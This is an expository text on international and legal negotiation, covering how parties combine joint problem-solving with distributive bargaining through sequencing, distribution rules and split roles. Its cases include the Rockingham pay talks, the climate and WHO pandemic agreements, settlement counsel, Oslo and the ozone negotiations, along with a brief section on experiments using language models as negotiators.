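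Case studies can still show how a strategy fails. A coalition can threaten to block an agreement in a body that decides by consensus. According to Odell, other countries are more likely to believe the threat if the coalition is large, includes powerful countries and has members who want similar things. He and Amrita Narlikar studied the Like Minded Group, a coalition of developing countries in the WTO that demanded concessions without offering much in return. It split and gained little. He and Susan Sell studied another developing-country coalition, on patents and medicines, which held together and did better. The contrast suggests that relying on claiming alone can be a poor strategy for weaker states. But medicines for poor countries also attracted more public sympathy than the Like Minded Group's demands, so strategy may explain only part of the difference.

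Hard bargaining sometimes works. Odell cites a study in which Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Elliott examined American threats to restrict trade unless other countries opened their markets. The United States gained more when the target depended heavily on the American market, and when the barrier was a visible one at the border. By 2010, researchers had no comparable evidence on strategies that mixed openness with claiming, only case studies that illustrated such strategies and their effects. Odell called for more systematic comparisons.

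Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Some classify a whole negotiation as either bargaining or problem solving, which hides the cases where one party is open while another claims value. Those are the cases that would show whether openness gets exploited. Odell prefers to place each party's behaviour on a scale from purely distributive to purely integrative.

Researchers disagree about standing organisations, perhaps partly because they use different methods. Bertram Spector and William Zartman concluded in 2003 that once states have set up an international regime, they stop competing for advantage and turn to solving problems. Scharpf expected nearly the reverse, a drift from problem solving into bargaining. Odell points to plenty of continuing competition in the United Nations Security Council, the WTO and the European Union, although others have found that problem solving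 has become routine in the Union's daily business. Both descriptions can be true of one organisation if its members solve problems in technical committees and bargain over budgets.

Many political scientists doubt that findings from experiments with students generalize well to diplomats, who have experience and instructions from their capitals. One study partly tested this by having government trade officials play a simulation during a WTO training programme. Under time pressure, the officials relied on fixed rules of thumb and did not respond to clear new information from the other side's moves. They also showed self-serving bias and struggled to tell which of the others' actions were meaningful signals. Despite their experience, they made errors that students also make. Professional negotiators may thus miss joint gains through misperception and still be skilled enough to exploit an open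 counterpart.

### Language models as negotiators

Since at least 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, as negotiators. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model bargain over the price of a single good. The researchers told some pairs only that a worthwhile deal existed, and gave others the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. When copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could exchange up to four messages, exact information raised their agreement rate from 70 to 93 per cent. But the average score for evenness, on which an equal split counts as 1, fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a split of about 70 to 30) to 0.24 (about 94 to 6).

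Other models responded differently to exact information. With six messages, it improved the combined score for agreement and evenness in seven of the ten models. In a separate exchange of two resources, similar to the trade between A and B, the researchers first told each side how the other ranked the resources. Adding the exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 per cent.

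Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found no reliable advantage for the better-informed side. Two copies of a model negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, in 100 trials for each condition. Scores ran from 0 for walking away to 1 for a party's ideal deal. When neither side knew the other's priorities, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45. Telling only the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average to 0.72 and lowered the seller's to 0.40. The informed sellers understood the buyers' priorities but tended to accommodate them without asking for enough in return.

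These sellers resemble Thompson's volunteers more than the experienced negotiators in Murnighan and colleagues' study. The main model, Qwen3, dates from 2025, and some of the newer models that Erdogan and colleagues tested did use exact information to press for a larger share. A model's failure to exploit an open counterpart is therefore weak evidence that openness is safe.

Such experiments are useful for testing procedures. Researchers know each side's true values, can run the same negotiation under several disclosure rules, and can find rules that break down even when negotiators pursue only their own gain. They can't learn from this how governments would respond, because a model has no parliament to satisfy and no reputation to protect in the next round of talks, and it pursues whatever goal is in its prompt. The models also differ so much that researchers would first have to know which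 one bargains like a government, which they could learn only from evidence about governments.

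## Separating the two tasks in time

If joint problem-solving and distributive bargaining get in each other's way, negotiators can try doing them at different times, an approach known as *sequencing*. They can choose among three orders:

- *Search first, divide later.* The parties look for good options together and only then bargain over who gets what.
- *Rule first, search later.* They agree on a *distribution rule*, a formula for sharing gains or costs, before anyone knows what the particular gains or costs will be.
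- *Divide first, improve later.* They bargain their way to an ordinary agreement, then look for another that all of them prefer.

Sequencing here means separating the two tasks in time while keeping all the issues open. It differs from taking the issues one at a time, which reduced groups' joint gains in the experiment by Weingart, Bennett and Brett.

### Searching first and dividing later

Walton and McKersie thought separating the two tasks in time was the ideal way to handle a mixed agenda, but doubted that negotiators could manage it. Fells lists their reasons. Parties may be unable to discuss an option without immediately working out how it would affect their own share. One party may only be pretending to cooperate. It is also hard to be open early in the talks if everyone knows a contest over shares will follow.

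The last of these is the most serious, because it does not depend on anyone's bad habits. Suppose A and B agree to explore their priorities on Monday and divide the two fish stocks on Tuesday. On Tuesday, each will use whatever it learned on Monday. A can foresee this, so on Monday it faces the choice described earlier, in which withholding earns it 10 points more than openness if B is open. Game theorists call this reasoning, from the last stage back to the first, *backward induction*. It implies that a timetable alone does not help two parties who think ahead and care only about their own shares. Such parties also need something that weakens the link between what each reveals in the first phase and what it gets in the second.

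Fells looked for such things in a real negotiation. In 1994, the City of Rockingham, a local authority near Perth in Western Australia with just over 200 employees, began negotiating its own agreement on pay and working conditions. Until then, its pay and conditions had followed an industry-wide standard. Management wanted to cope with a growing workload without raising local taxes, and the unions had little hope of getting a pay rise any other way. The two sides applied together for a federal grant and used it to hire a facilitator.

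Management and the union began with a search, in which joint teams reviewed working methods in most parts of the organisation and the negotiating committee split into small groups to draw up an open list of fifteen topics. From about the fifth meeting, the committee worked through specific clauses. A few key negotiators then settled the remaining issues of working hours, the length of the agreement and pay in three long meetings of offers, counter-offers and adjournments. At one point, management was offering pay rises of 3 per cent at once and 3 per cent a year later, and a union negotiator suggested 3 per cent at once, 2 per cent after nine months and 2 per cent after fifteen.

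Fells thinks the coming pay talks did not spoil the search for savings because the two tasks were kept apart and only loosely linked. Rockingham looked for savings before it negotiated pay, and mostly used different people for each. Management never priced each improvement, so nobody had to haggle over each suggestion. It made one pay offer, which depended on its expected tax revenue and on pay rises elsewhere as well as on the savings.

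However, diluting the link between ideas and pay weakens the staff's incentive to offer ideas as well as their incentive to hide them. If a new way of working would save management 100 but cause the staff inconvenience equivalent to 20, they gain by suggesting it only if more than a fifth of the saving reaches their pay.

The clerical workers at Rockingham also reasoned backwards, and concluded that they should be open. One of their negotiators said they wanted to "put the positive stuff up first". They expected that once management had confirmed their ideas would raise productivity, it would find it hard to refuse them more money. A party that thinks ahead therefore has reason to withhold only the information that would weaken its later claim. Information about savings strengthened the clerical workers' claim, and the savings could be found without anyone knowing the smallest pay rise the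 workers would accept.

The manual workers' representatives had less success with the change of phase. The committee had asked them what their members wanted, so they presented a list of claims. They thought they were being open, but the chief management negotiator took the list as an opening bid and asked what management would get in return.

Conditions at Rockingham were favourable because the authority was growing, the two sides had no history of conflict, and both needed an agreement. Nobody measured how much of the possible joint gain the two sides missed, and some employees felt that they had given up a lot. The case shows that negotiators can move from one task to the other without a breakdown, but it provides little evidence of how they would fare with more at stake and less goodwill.

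#### Inventing without committing

Fisher and Ury's advice to invent options before judging them follows the same order on a smaller scale. The parties agree that a suggestion made while inventing options is not an offer, so nobody has to defend it or stand by it later.

Treaty negotiators have a formal equivalent in the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The governments negotiating a pandemic treaty at the World Health Organization (WHO) followed this principle. In the draft WHO published in May 2024, green marked text on which they had reached initial agreement, yellow marked initial convergence, and square brackets marked divergent views. A government that had accepted a green passage could still withdraw its consent if it was dissatisfied with the rest of the treaty.

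This protects a party's offers but not its information. If A suggests that it take issue 1 and leave issue 2 to B, A can withdraw the suggestion, but B has already learned something about which issue A prefers. A can reveal less by mentioning several options, including some it does not want, but the search then takes longer.

### Agreeing on a rule first

If A and B already know how they will share whatever they find, they don't need a second phase in which one could use the other's openness against it. The joint ventures that Scharpf and Mohr describe work this way. The Swiss federal government did too, since a fixed allocation of ministerial posts among the parties helped them cooperate in office despite competing in elections.

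The parties still have to agree on the rule, and if they can foresee what it will give each of them, they will bargain over it as hard as they would have over the gains. Agreement is easier when they cannot tell who will benefit. Scharpf and Mohr call this condition a *veil of ignorance*, the philosopher John Rawls's term for people imagined choosing principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Negotiators know who they are but do not always know how a rule will affect them, a condition the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called a *veil of uncertainty*.

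Suppose two firms will need a common technical standard. The best standard will be worth 90 to the firm whose research fits it and 30 to the other, while a compromise would be worth 50 to each. Before the research begins, each firm thinks it has an even chance of being the one whose research fits. A rule that they will adopt the standard with the highest combined value is then worth 60 to each on average, so both accept it. Once the results are in, the firm whose research doesn't fit would prefer the compromise.

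The firms need not be completely uncertain about which of them will get the 90. A firm accepts the rule if its chance of getting the 90 is better than one in three, because at one in three it expects 50 from the rule, the same as the compromise would give it. If both firms already know that one of them has a 70 per cent chance, the other, with 30 per cent, refuses.

This is consistent with the record of the telecommunications committees, which agreed on standards much more easily before rival products were on the market. Scharpf and Mohr also cite a group of competing firms that could do joint research only once it was clear that they were all still very far from a marketable product.

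Telecommunications committees sometimes use timing to avoid negotiating. Philipp Genschel found that when the work of several committees overlapped, whichever was furthest ahead set its own standard and the others adapted to it. This works because everyone prefers compatible standards, but it also favors the fastest committee, which gets the standard it likes best.

#### After the veil lifts

As the parties search for joint gains, each learns how the rule will affect it. They therefore have to fix the rule early and stick to it even after some of them regret it. In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller, both would sign an efficient rule before learning their own figures, but about four in ten would leave afterwards if they could. Where any change requires unanimity, a rule can remain in force long after the conditions that made it seem fair have changed, as in the joint-decision trap.

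Benz and colleagues recommended that Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein negotiate general distribution rules separately from individual projects, so that officials could consider each project on its merits. They had conducted nearly seventy interviews in the two states. One of the researchers, Reinhard Zintl, later reread the transcripts and found that officials argued mostly about how to apply an accepted norm of fair division to accepted facts. He found little sign that they disputed which norm applied or manipulated the facts.

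The researchers did not expect this or ask about it systematically, so the evidence is incidental. It is still believable, because these officials knew each other's circumstances so well that a false claim would have astonished them. A government negotiating with 190 others usually knows far less about most of them.

Concern for fairness can also make agreement harder when no fair outcome is available. Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein argued for years over another motorway crossing of the Elbe and the site of a large airport. Each possible site for such a project favours one side. If both states would gain from either site, a state that cares only about its own benefit will accept the site that is worse for it rather than have nothing built, but the more it cares about fairness, the more likely it is to refuse.

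The two states could offset a decision that favors one with a later decision that favors the other, but the state that concedes first has to trust a later government to repay it. In 1984, their leaders combined waste disposal, airport planning, roads and public transport in a single package. The specialist committees of the two parliaments then examined each part separately by their own criteria. They rejected none of it, but there was more resistance from the towns that were supposed to accept Hamburg's waste, for whom the division of benefits and burdens was still unsettled.

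### Why a fair rule still rewards lies

Even a rule that everyone accepts and nobody can back out of relies on what the parties say about themselves. Suppose A and B agree to divide 100 points among the issues to state how much each is worth to them. They then adopt the deal on the Pareto frontier that gives both the same number of points, according to the stated values. The rule ignores no-agreement values as long as both parties get more than those values, so neither gains by exaggerating its no-agreement value.

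If both tell the truth, A takes issue 1, B takes issue 2, and each gets 60. Now suppose that B is honest, but A claims that issue 1 is worth only 41 to it and issue 2 is worth 59. B values issue 1 at 40, so A still appears to care slightly more about it and still gets all of it. But A now seems to get only 41 points from its issue while B gets 60 from issue 2, so the rule compensates A with a share *x* of issue 2. The stated points are equal when

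41 + 59*x* = 60(1 − *x*),

which makes *x* about 16 per cent. On paper, each party gets 50.4 points. In fact, A gets 60 points from issue 1 and 6.4 from its share of issue 2, or 66.4 in all, while B really does get 50.4.

B can misstate its values in the same way, giving 59 for issue 1 and 41 for issue 2. If both lie, A appears to want issue 2 and B appears to want issue 1, so they swap the wrong issues. Each gets 59 by its stated values but only 40 by its true ones.

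| | B tells the truth | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| **A tells the truth** | A 60, B 60 | A 50.4, B 66.4 |
| **A lies** | A 66.4, B 50.4 | A 40, B 40 |

Game theorists call this a game of *Chicken*, after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Here, each side wants to lie while the other tells the truth. A gains 6.4 points by lying if B is honest, but gains 10.4 by telling the truth if B lies.

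The rule is still an improvement on the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, in which both parties withhold and get 50 points. Under the rule, if these are the only statements available and neither party knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each lies about 38 per cent of the time. Each then averages about 56.4 points, although in one negotiation out of seven both lie and end up with 40.

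Lying well also requires knowing what the other side will claim. A can safely claim 41 for issue 1 because it knows B will claim 40. If A goes slightly too far and claims 39 for issue 1 and 61 for issue 2, it appears to care more about issue 2 than B does. The rule then gives A 83 per cent of issue 2 and nothing else, which is worth only 33 points to A, barely more than no agreement.

A party that knows little about the other's values therefore takes a risk whenever it exaggerates its own. This is a reason for the parties to state their values simultaneously, before they have talked much, and a reason not to combine such a rule with a long exploratory phase. The more B says about its priorities in that phase, the more precisely A can misstate its own values under the rule afterwards.

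### Dividing first and improving later

In 1985, Raiffa suggested that negotiators who have just reached an agreement should look for a better one. He called the result a *post-settlement settlement*. The first agreement stands unless every party prefers the new one, so no party can end up with less than it has already secured.

Suppose A and B have agreed to halve both issues, which gives each 50 points. If both are then open about their priorities, they discover the full trade. If only B is open, A can still pretend to share B's priorities and take almost the whole improvement, ending with nearly 67 points while B stays at 50. But B cannot fall below 50, whereas in the game without a prior settlement, openness could leave it with 45. A party that withheld its priorities only to protect itself therefore no longer needs to, though one that hopes to exploit the other still has a reason to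 do so.

The earlier results on shared ownership give some further support, because each party now owns half of each fish stock. If the parties can pay each other and their private values meet the same conditions as those of the two partners in a firm, full efficiency is possible in principle.

Backward reasoning causes trouble here too. If A and B expect a second round, they know that the first agreement will be its starting point, so they will fight harder over it. Suppose they will share any later improvement equally. If A gets 55 per cent of both issues in the first round and B gets 45 per cent, both then gain 9 points and finish with 64 and 54. A keeps most of the advantage it won in the first round.

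The proposal should therefore work best when nobody expects it. Surprise is easier to arrange in a single lawsuit or company sale than in an organisation whose members meet every year. Governments may also be reluctant to reopen a treaty they have just defended at home, even to get a better one.

### The climate convention

Governments often begin with a framework treaty and leave the figures for later. The best-known example is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. Its parties agreed to report their emissions and adopted the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Developed countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. The richest also promised new money for developing countries but did not specify an amount.

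Almost every government joined the convention, though many might not have if it had assigned them binding cuts. It did include a principle for dividing the burden, that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". This principle is not a distribution rule, because it doesn't produce a figure or even a ranking. Governments could therefore all sign it and still disagree about how much their responsibilities should differ.

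Governments had to agree on figures in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emissions targets for developed countries relative to 1990. By then each government could largely tell how a target would affect it, because it knew how its emissions had changed since 1990. Russia's emissions had fallen steeply with the collapse of Soviet industry. Its target was to stay at the 1990 level, so it could expect to have spare emission rights to sell without further effort. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound developed countries without also binding developing ones.

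The convention specified one part of the division from the start by listing the countries that have to provide money. A country can be added to the list only with its own approval. South Korea and Singapore have become rich since 1992 but are still not on it, and countries that benefit from the list as it stands have little reason to change it.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped trying to divide emissions cuts among themselves, and each now sets its own target. This ended one deadlock, but there is no guarantee that the targets add up to enough to meet the common objective. Governments still bargain over money. At Baku in 2024, they set a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead, after developing countries had called for $1.3 trillion.

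A treaty with binding figures might have failed altogether in 1992, so postponing the division was not clearly a mistake. The delay helped the parties learn, because emission reports and expert assessments under the convention narrowed their disagreements about the facts. But each government also learned from these facts what every proposed formula would cost it, which made the division harder.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

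The governments that negotiated the Pandemic Agreement also put off its hardest question, the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They had planned to adopt the agreement in May 2024 but could not agree in time, according to Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025). They adopted it on 20 May 2025, after three years of talks, and left those details to an annex that they had yet to negotiate. Greenup and Morich (2025), in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, expected another difficult round.

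The annex concerns a trade across issues. Wealthy countries mainly want fast access to samples and genetic data from new pathogens so that their scientists and companies can develop vaccines, tests and drugs. Poorer countries mainly want a reliable share of those products. Both sides accept the obligations to share pathogen material and the resulting products in principle, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026).

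A country has to share its data within days, but the vaccines it expects in return come months later. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, which helped others to develop vaccines very quickly. Rich countries then bought several times what their populations needed, while poorer ones waited. Governments that remember this want guarantees before they hand over data, because afterwards they will have nothing left to withhold. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told NPR that they want these guarantees to be "ironclad".

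Some of them propose keeping the data in a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with WHO. The contract could require a company to supply part of any resulting product at a reduced price. WHO's existing system for pandemic influenza works similarly. The African Group has proposed that countries or regions keep control of the material, and that manufacturers sign one contract with them for access and another with WHO for the benefits (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*). Wealthy countries object that such conditions would slow research when speed matters most.

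Wealthy countries have already agreed that 20 per cent of the vaccines produced in a pandemic emergency would go to WHO, so the size of the share is not the main obstacle. The parties accepted this distribution rule before anyone knew what the next pandemic would be. But they can still partly predict how it will affect them, because they know which countries have large vaccine manufacturers, even if they don't know where the next outbreak will start. A country without any has good reason to ask who will make the manufacturers deliver.

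James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, suggests attaching the conditions to the products. Scientists and companies would get the data freely, but a company would have to sign a contract on fair access before it could sell the resulting product in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the Third World Network, replies that poorer countries would lose their bargaining power when they release the data, and that a company could refuse to sign years later. The company's choice would probably depend on which countries demanded the contract, since it could give up a small market more easily than a large one.

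The governments did not fully separate the agreement from its annex. Despite KBIA's headline, nobody has signed the agreement, because the resolution in which the World Health Assembly (2025) adopted it opens it for signature only after the Assembly has also adopted the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Delaying signature until the annex is adopted protects poorer countries, which might otherwise have bound themselves to the rest of the agreement and then found the wealthy ones in no hurry to finish the annex. But a year and a half after the adoption, the parts on which everyone agrees are still waiting for the part on which they do not.

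The World Health Assembly had told a working group to submit the annex to its May 2026 session, but the group missed that deadline. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that at its eighth meeting, in September 2026, the group was still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Delegates cannot settle that definition without also affecting who gives up what, even though both questions look technical and suited to joint problem-solving. A wider definition means that countries have to share more pathogens and companies may have to give up more products.

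The annex was still unfinished when the ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the delegates cited significant progress on both access and benefits. They planned further sessions for January, February and March 2027 and reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who co-chaired the last stage of the talks on the main agreement, has joined the working group's leadership.

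Meanwhile, the alternatives to an agreement are changing. The United States has left WHO and is making separate deals with individual countries, and some of these deals exchange pathogen data for health aid. Moon fears that they will undermine the common system. A country with such a deal already gets something for its data, so it has less to lose if the annex fails. If American companies can obtain data through these deals, they also have less reason to sign a contract with WHO. The longer the division stays unsettled, the more such deals governments can make, and the less the common system may have left to divide.

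## Giving the two tasks to different people

The main weakness of separating the two tasks in time is that A and B still remember, when they bargain, what they told each other during joint problem-solving. *Splitting* gives joint problem-solving and distributive bargaining to different people or bodies. Searchers from each side talk openly with each other and look for good agreements. The bargainers learn which options the searchers found, but not everything they said.

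Scharpf and Mohr, in a study that Scharpf later reprinted in *Games Real Actors Play* (1997), write that overcoming the dilemma takes mutual trust and agreement on fair rules for distribution. Giving the two tasks to different people could reduce the need for trust, because the bargainers cannot exploit information they have not heard.

### What the bargainers do not learn

Suppose A and B each appoint a searcher. The searchers compare priorities and give the bargainers three options: the full trade, an even split of both issues, and the reverse of the full trade. A's bargainer works out that these are worth 60, 50 and 40 to A, but is not told what they are worth to B. If the searchers presented only the full trade, A's bargainer could infer that B prefers issue 2, though not by how much.

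A party's no-agreement value is the easiest information to protect in this way. The search does not depend on it, so B does not have to tell its own searcher, who then cannot reveal it.

The more a leak would reveal, the more secure the arrangement has to be. If B's searcher says nothing useful, the parties halve both issues and B gets 50. If B's searcher is open and nothing leaks, B gets 60. Suppose a leak of B's priorities lets A push B down to 45, as in the simplified game. B then does better on average with an open searcher as long as the chance of a leak is below two thirds. If the searcher also knew B's minimum and a leak left B with 30, the chance would have to be below one third.

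The risk of a leak grows with the number of parties. If B's searcher speaks openly to searchers from nine other governments, and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing on what they hear, the chance that at least one leaks is about 61 per cent. With nineteen others, it is about 86 per cent.

The searchers' own employers have the most to gain from a leak. A gets 70 points instead of 60 if its searcher repeats what B's searcher said, so A has reason to ask. A could also tell its searcher to mislead B's searcher. If both of A's representatives do whatever serves A best, they are in effect one negotiator, and the limits that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved still apply. Splitting the tasks can overcome those limits only if the searchers are more candid than is best for their employers.

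Splitting therefore makes four demands on the parties and the people who act for them:

- The searchers must not tell the bargainers what they heard.
- Their mandate must let them discuss options that their side has not approved.
- Experts must report what they find without arguing for their own side.
- The *principals*, meaning the governments, companies or individuals for whom the negotiators act, must accept results they did not shape.

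### Settlement counsel

In a lawsuit, a client can hire one lawyer to prepare for trial and another, the settlement counsel, to look for an agreement. William Coyne argued for this arrangement in *The Case for Settlement Counsel* (1999). ACC Docket's *Case Studies in Settlement Counsel* describes a two-track version in which both lawyers work at the same time. Even if the case doesn't settle, the client may find out earlier whether a trial will be necessary.

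ADR Times' *Is Settlement Counsel a New Trend in Litigation?* compares this with a version in which trial lawyers take over only after settlement talks fail. The client then never pays two lawyers at once, but gives up the pressure a lawsuit creates. Cases often settle when they reach a major step, such as the questioning of witnesses under oath, because going on means more cost, anxiety and loss of privacy, which lower both sides' no-agreement values.

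Neither version reliably keeps information from the people who will use it. Lawyers normally have to tell their clients what matters to the case, and the clients can tell their trial lawyers. American federal courts do not admit settlement offers as proof of what a disputed claim is worth, but a trial lawyer who has heard of a damaging document can still demand to see it. If the metallurgist Les Winston had hired a settlement counsel to describe his second process to the company's settlement counsel, the company would soon have known about it.

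The lawyers' incentives can change even if the barrier is weak. In collaborative law, the lawyers on both sides promise to withdraw if the case goes to court, so they gain no trial work from a failed negotiation, and both clients would have to pay to hire new lawyers.

Lawyers can also supply a reputation that their clients lack. A lawyer who will face the same opponents for years has a reason to protect that reputation, unlike a client who expects to sue only once. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued in 1994 that a client can make a promise to be open believable by hiring a lawyer known for being open. This should work best where lawyers meet often and hear about each other's conduct, as divorce lawyers in one city do. In Canada, according to *Settlement Counsel* (2017), the contrast between preparing for trial and preparing to settle has changed practice mostly in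 family and general civil cases, and less in commercial ones.

### Unofficial talks

Diplomats find it hard to explore ideas because others may take a tentative suggestion for a change of policy. Unofficial talks, often called track two diplomacy, reduce this risk. From the 1970s, the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman brought politically influential Israelis and Palestinians together in private workshops. The participants spoke only for themselves, and their task was to understand the conflict and think of solutions, without negotiating an agreement. Few people were suitable, because Kelman needed participants who were independent enough to explore ideas but close enough to their leaders to influence them.

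In the Oslo talks, such a search succeeded. In January 1993, two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, met Ahmed Qurei, a senior official of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), in Norway. The Israeli government could have disowned the academics at any time. In May it sent the director-general of its foreign ministry, Uri Savir, and the two sides signed a declaration of principles in September.

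Because the academics had no authority, they could explore freely, but the PLO could not treat their words as commitments. Once there was something to bargain over, Israel had to send an official. Qurei took part throughout, so the Palestinian side did not separate the two tasks. The declaration postponed the hardest questions, including Jerusalem, refugees and borders, and later talks did not settle them.

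Official negotiators sometimes explore options beyond their instructions. In July 1982, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the American and Soviet delegations at talks on medium-range nuclear missiles, worked out a package during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have limited each side to 75 missile launchers in Europe and kept the new American Pershing II missile out. Both governments rejected it. Nitze and Kvitsinsky knew what they had gained in return for each concession, but their superiors saw mainly what they were being asked to give up.

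People also judge a proposal by who makes it. In the 1980s, Lee Ross and colleagues described a plan for nuclear arms cuts to Americans and asked whom it favoured. About 90 per cent thought it good for the United States or even-handed when told that President Reagan had proposed it. The figure was 80 per cent when they were told it came from independent analysts, and 44 per cent when they were told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. A joint team of searchers may therefore get a fairer hearing than an opponent would, unless their own side suspects them of having changed loyalties.

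### Technical committees

Governments can also assign the search to technical experts. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. That autumn, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban.

The number of stations was also a political question. More stations in the Soviet Union meant more foreigners inside a secretive state, while fewer meant a greater risk that the United States would miss a test. In January 1959, the American government produced new data suggesting that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and it asked to revise the experts' findings. The Soviet government had treated the findings as settled and saw the request as an attempt to get better terms. The 1963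 treaty did not cover underground tests.

The Group of Scientific Experts, which began work at the Geneva disarmament conference in 1976, was a later group that worked further from the bargaining. It designed and tested a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake data but had no authority to negotiate a ban. For much of that time, governments were not negotiating one, so a technical finding did not immediately strengthen or weaken anyone's position. When governments negotiated a comprehensive ban between 1994 and 1996, they could use methods that scientists from many countries had already tried together.

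### The ozone negotiations

The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy it. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a committee in 1977 to review the science.

The governments began by arguing over how to divide the costs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to restrict CFCs in spray cans, as most of them had already done. The European Community wanted a limit on production capacity, which it already had and could easily meet. Each side asked the other to bear most of the new costs. The governments adopted a convention in Vienna in March 1985 that covered research and the exchange of information but contained no controls.

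They then moved much of the search to other settings. NASA, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies sponsored a joint assessment of the ozone layer by about 150 scientists, published in 1986. The same year, officials, scientists and industry representatives attended informal workshops in Rome and in Leesburg, Virginia, where they could compare ways of controlling CFCs before defending national positions. In April 1987, UNEP gathered scientists in Würzburg to compare what their models predicted under different controls. The results strengthened the case for covering more than the two most common CFCs, a step the Community had resisted.

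Scientific work also let countries trade off one chemical against another. Scientists had estimated how much ozone a tonne of each chemical would destroy. The treaty used these estimates as weights and limited each country's weighted total of five CFCs, so a country could keep more of the one it needed most by cutting the others further. This helped Japan, whose electronics industry relied on CFC-113 as a solvent. Because of the weights, Japan did not have to prove how much the solvent was worth to it.

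Diplomats bargained over the size of the cuts. According to *International Multilateral Negotiation* (Zartman, 1994), the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang presided over both the 1985 and the 1987 conferences. The United States had wanted eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the Community had offered much less. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the five CFCs by the end of the century, and developing countries with low consumption got ten more years to comply. Scientific evidence supported large cuts, but the 50 per cent figure was a compromise.

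The same people sometimes did both tasks. Robert Watson of NASA, who led the scientific assessment, also advised the American delegation. This did little harm, because facts about the atmosphere do not reveal what a government would accept. The Montreal talks are therefore good evidence that joint research can narrow disagreements, but they do little to show whether governments can keep secrets from their own bargainers.

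The Protocol's later assessment panels had to deal with more sensitive information. Companies knew how hard it would be for them to replace CFCs, and had reason to exaggerate the difficulty to get looser limits. The parties appointed many engineers from those companies to technical committees. Edward Parson, who has written a history of the ozone agreements, argues that the engineers took part willingly because they learned from each other how to solve problems in their own firms. A company that kept its experts away would have missed the chance to learn from the others. An engineer who claimed that a substitute could not work had to convince other engineers who might already be using it.

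The committees reported what was feasible, and the governments set the limits. In 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They also bargained over money and in 1990 created a fund of $160 million over three years for developing countries, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined.

Bargaining became harder to keep out of the experts' work when they had to judge individual requests. Farmers used methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, and governments could request exemptions for critical uses. One technical committee reviewed the requests crop by crop, so its judgement decided how much of the chemical each country's farmers could keep. The parties disagreed so strongly about the exemptions, especially the large American ones, that they held an extraordinary meeting in 2004.

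### Persuasion or coalition-building

The political scientist Peter Haas credits the ozone agreement largely to an *epistemic community*, a network of professionals who share beliefs about how a problem arises, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. He argues that governments turn to such people for advice when they are unsure of their own interests. Atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials at UNEP and in the American government agreed on the danger of CFCs and helped turn that view into policy. Haas had earlier explained Mediterranean countries' cooperation against pollution in a similar way.

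Sebenius replied in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, in the same 1992 issue of *International Organization* as Haas's article on CFCs. He describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" who care more about getting a particular policy adopted than about material gain, and who try to recruit enough others to win. They influence the outcome by changing which agreements the parties think are possible and worthwhile. Sebenius grants that Haas is right to stress learning, but objects that Haas has practically no theory of the bargaining through which the experts finally get their way.

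An example shows why learning and bargaining are hard to separate. Suppose a cut in pollution would cost 50, and party A thinks it is worth 30 and party B thinks it is worth 10. Its combined value of 40 is less than the cost, so they have no reason to pay for it. Experts then persuade both that the damage is twice as bad as they thought, which raises the values to 60 and 20. The cut now yields a gain of 30, and if the parties share it equally, A pays 45 and B pays 5.

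If the experts persuade only A, the values are 60 and 10. The cut is still worthwhile, with a gain of 20, but A pays the whole 50. Each party therefore does best by appearing unconvinced while the experts convince the other. The new knowledge that creates the joint gain also affects how the parties divide it.

Events in Washington support Sebenius. In 1987, members of the Reagan administration fought over whether to seek strict controls. The evidence alone did not persuade the opponents, and supporters of the controls won only after the dispute reached the president.

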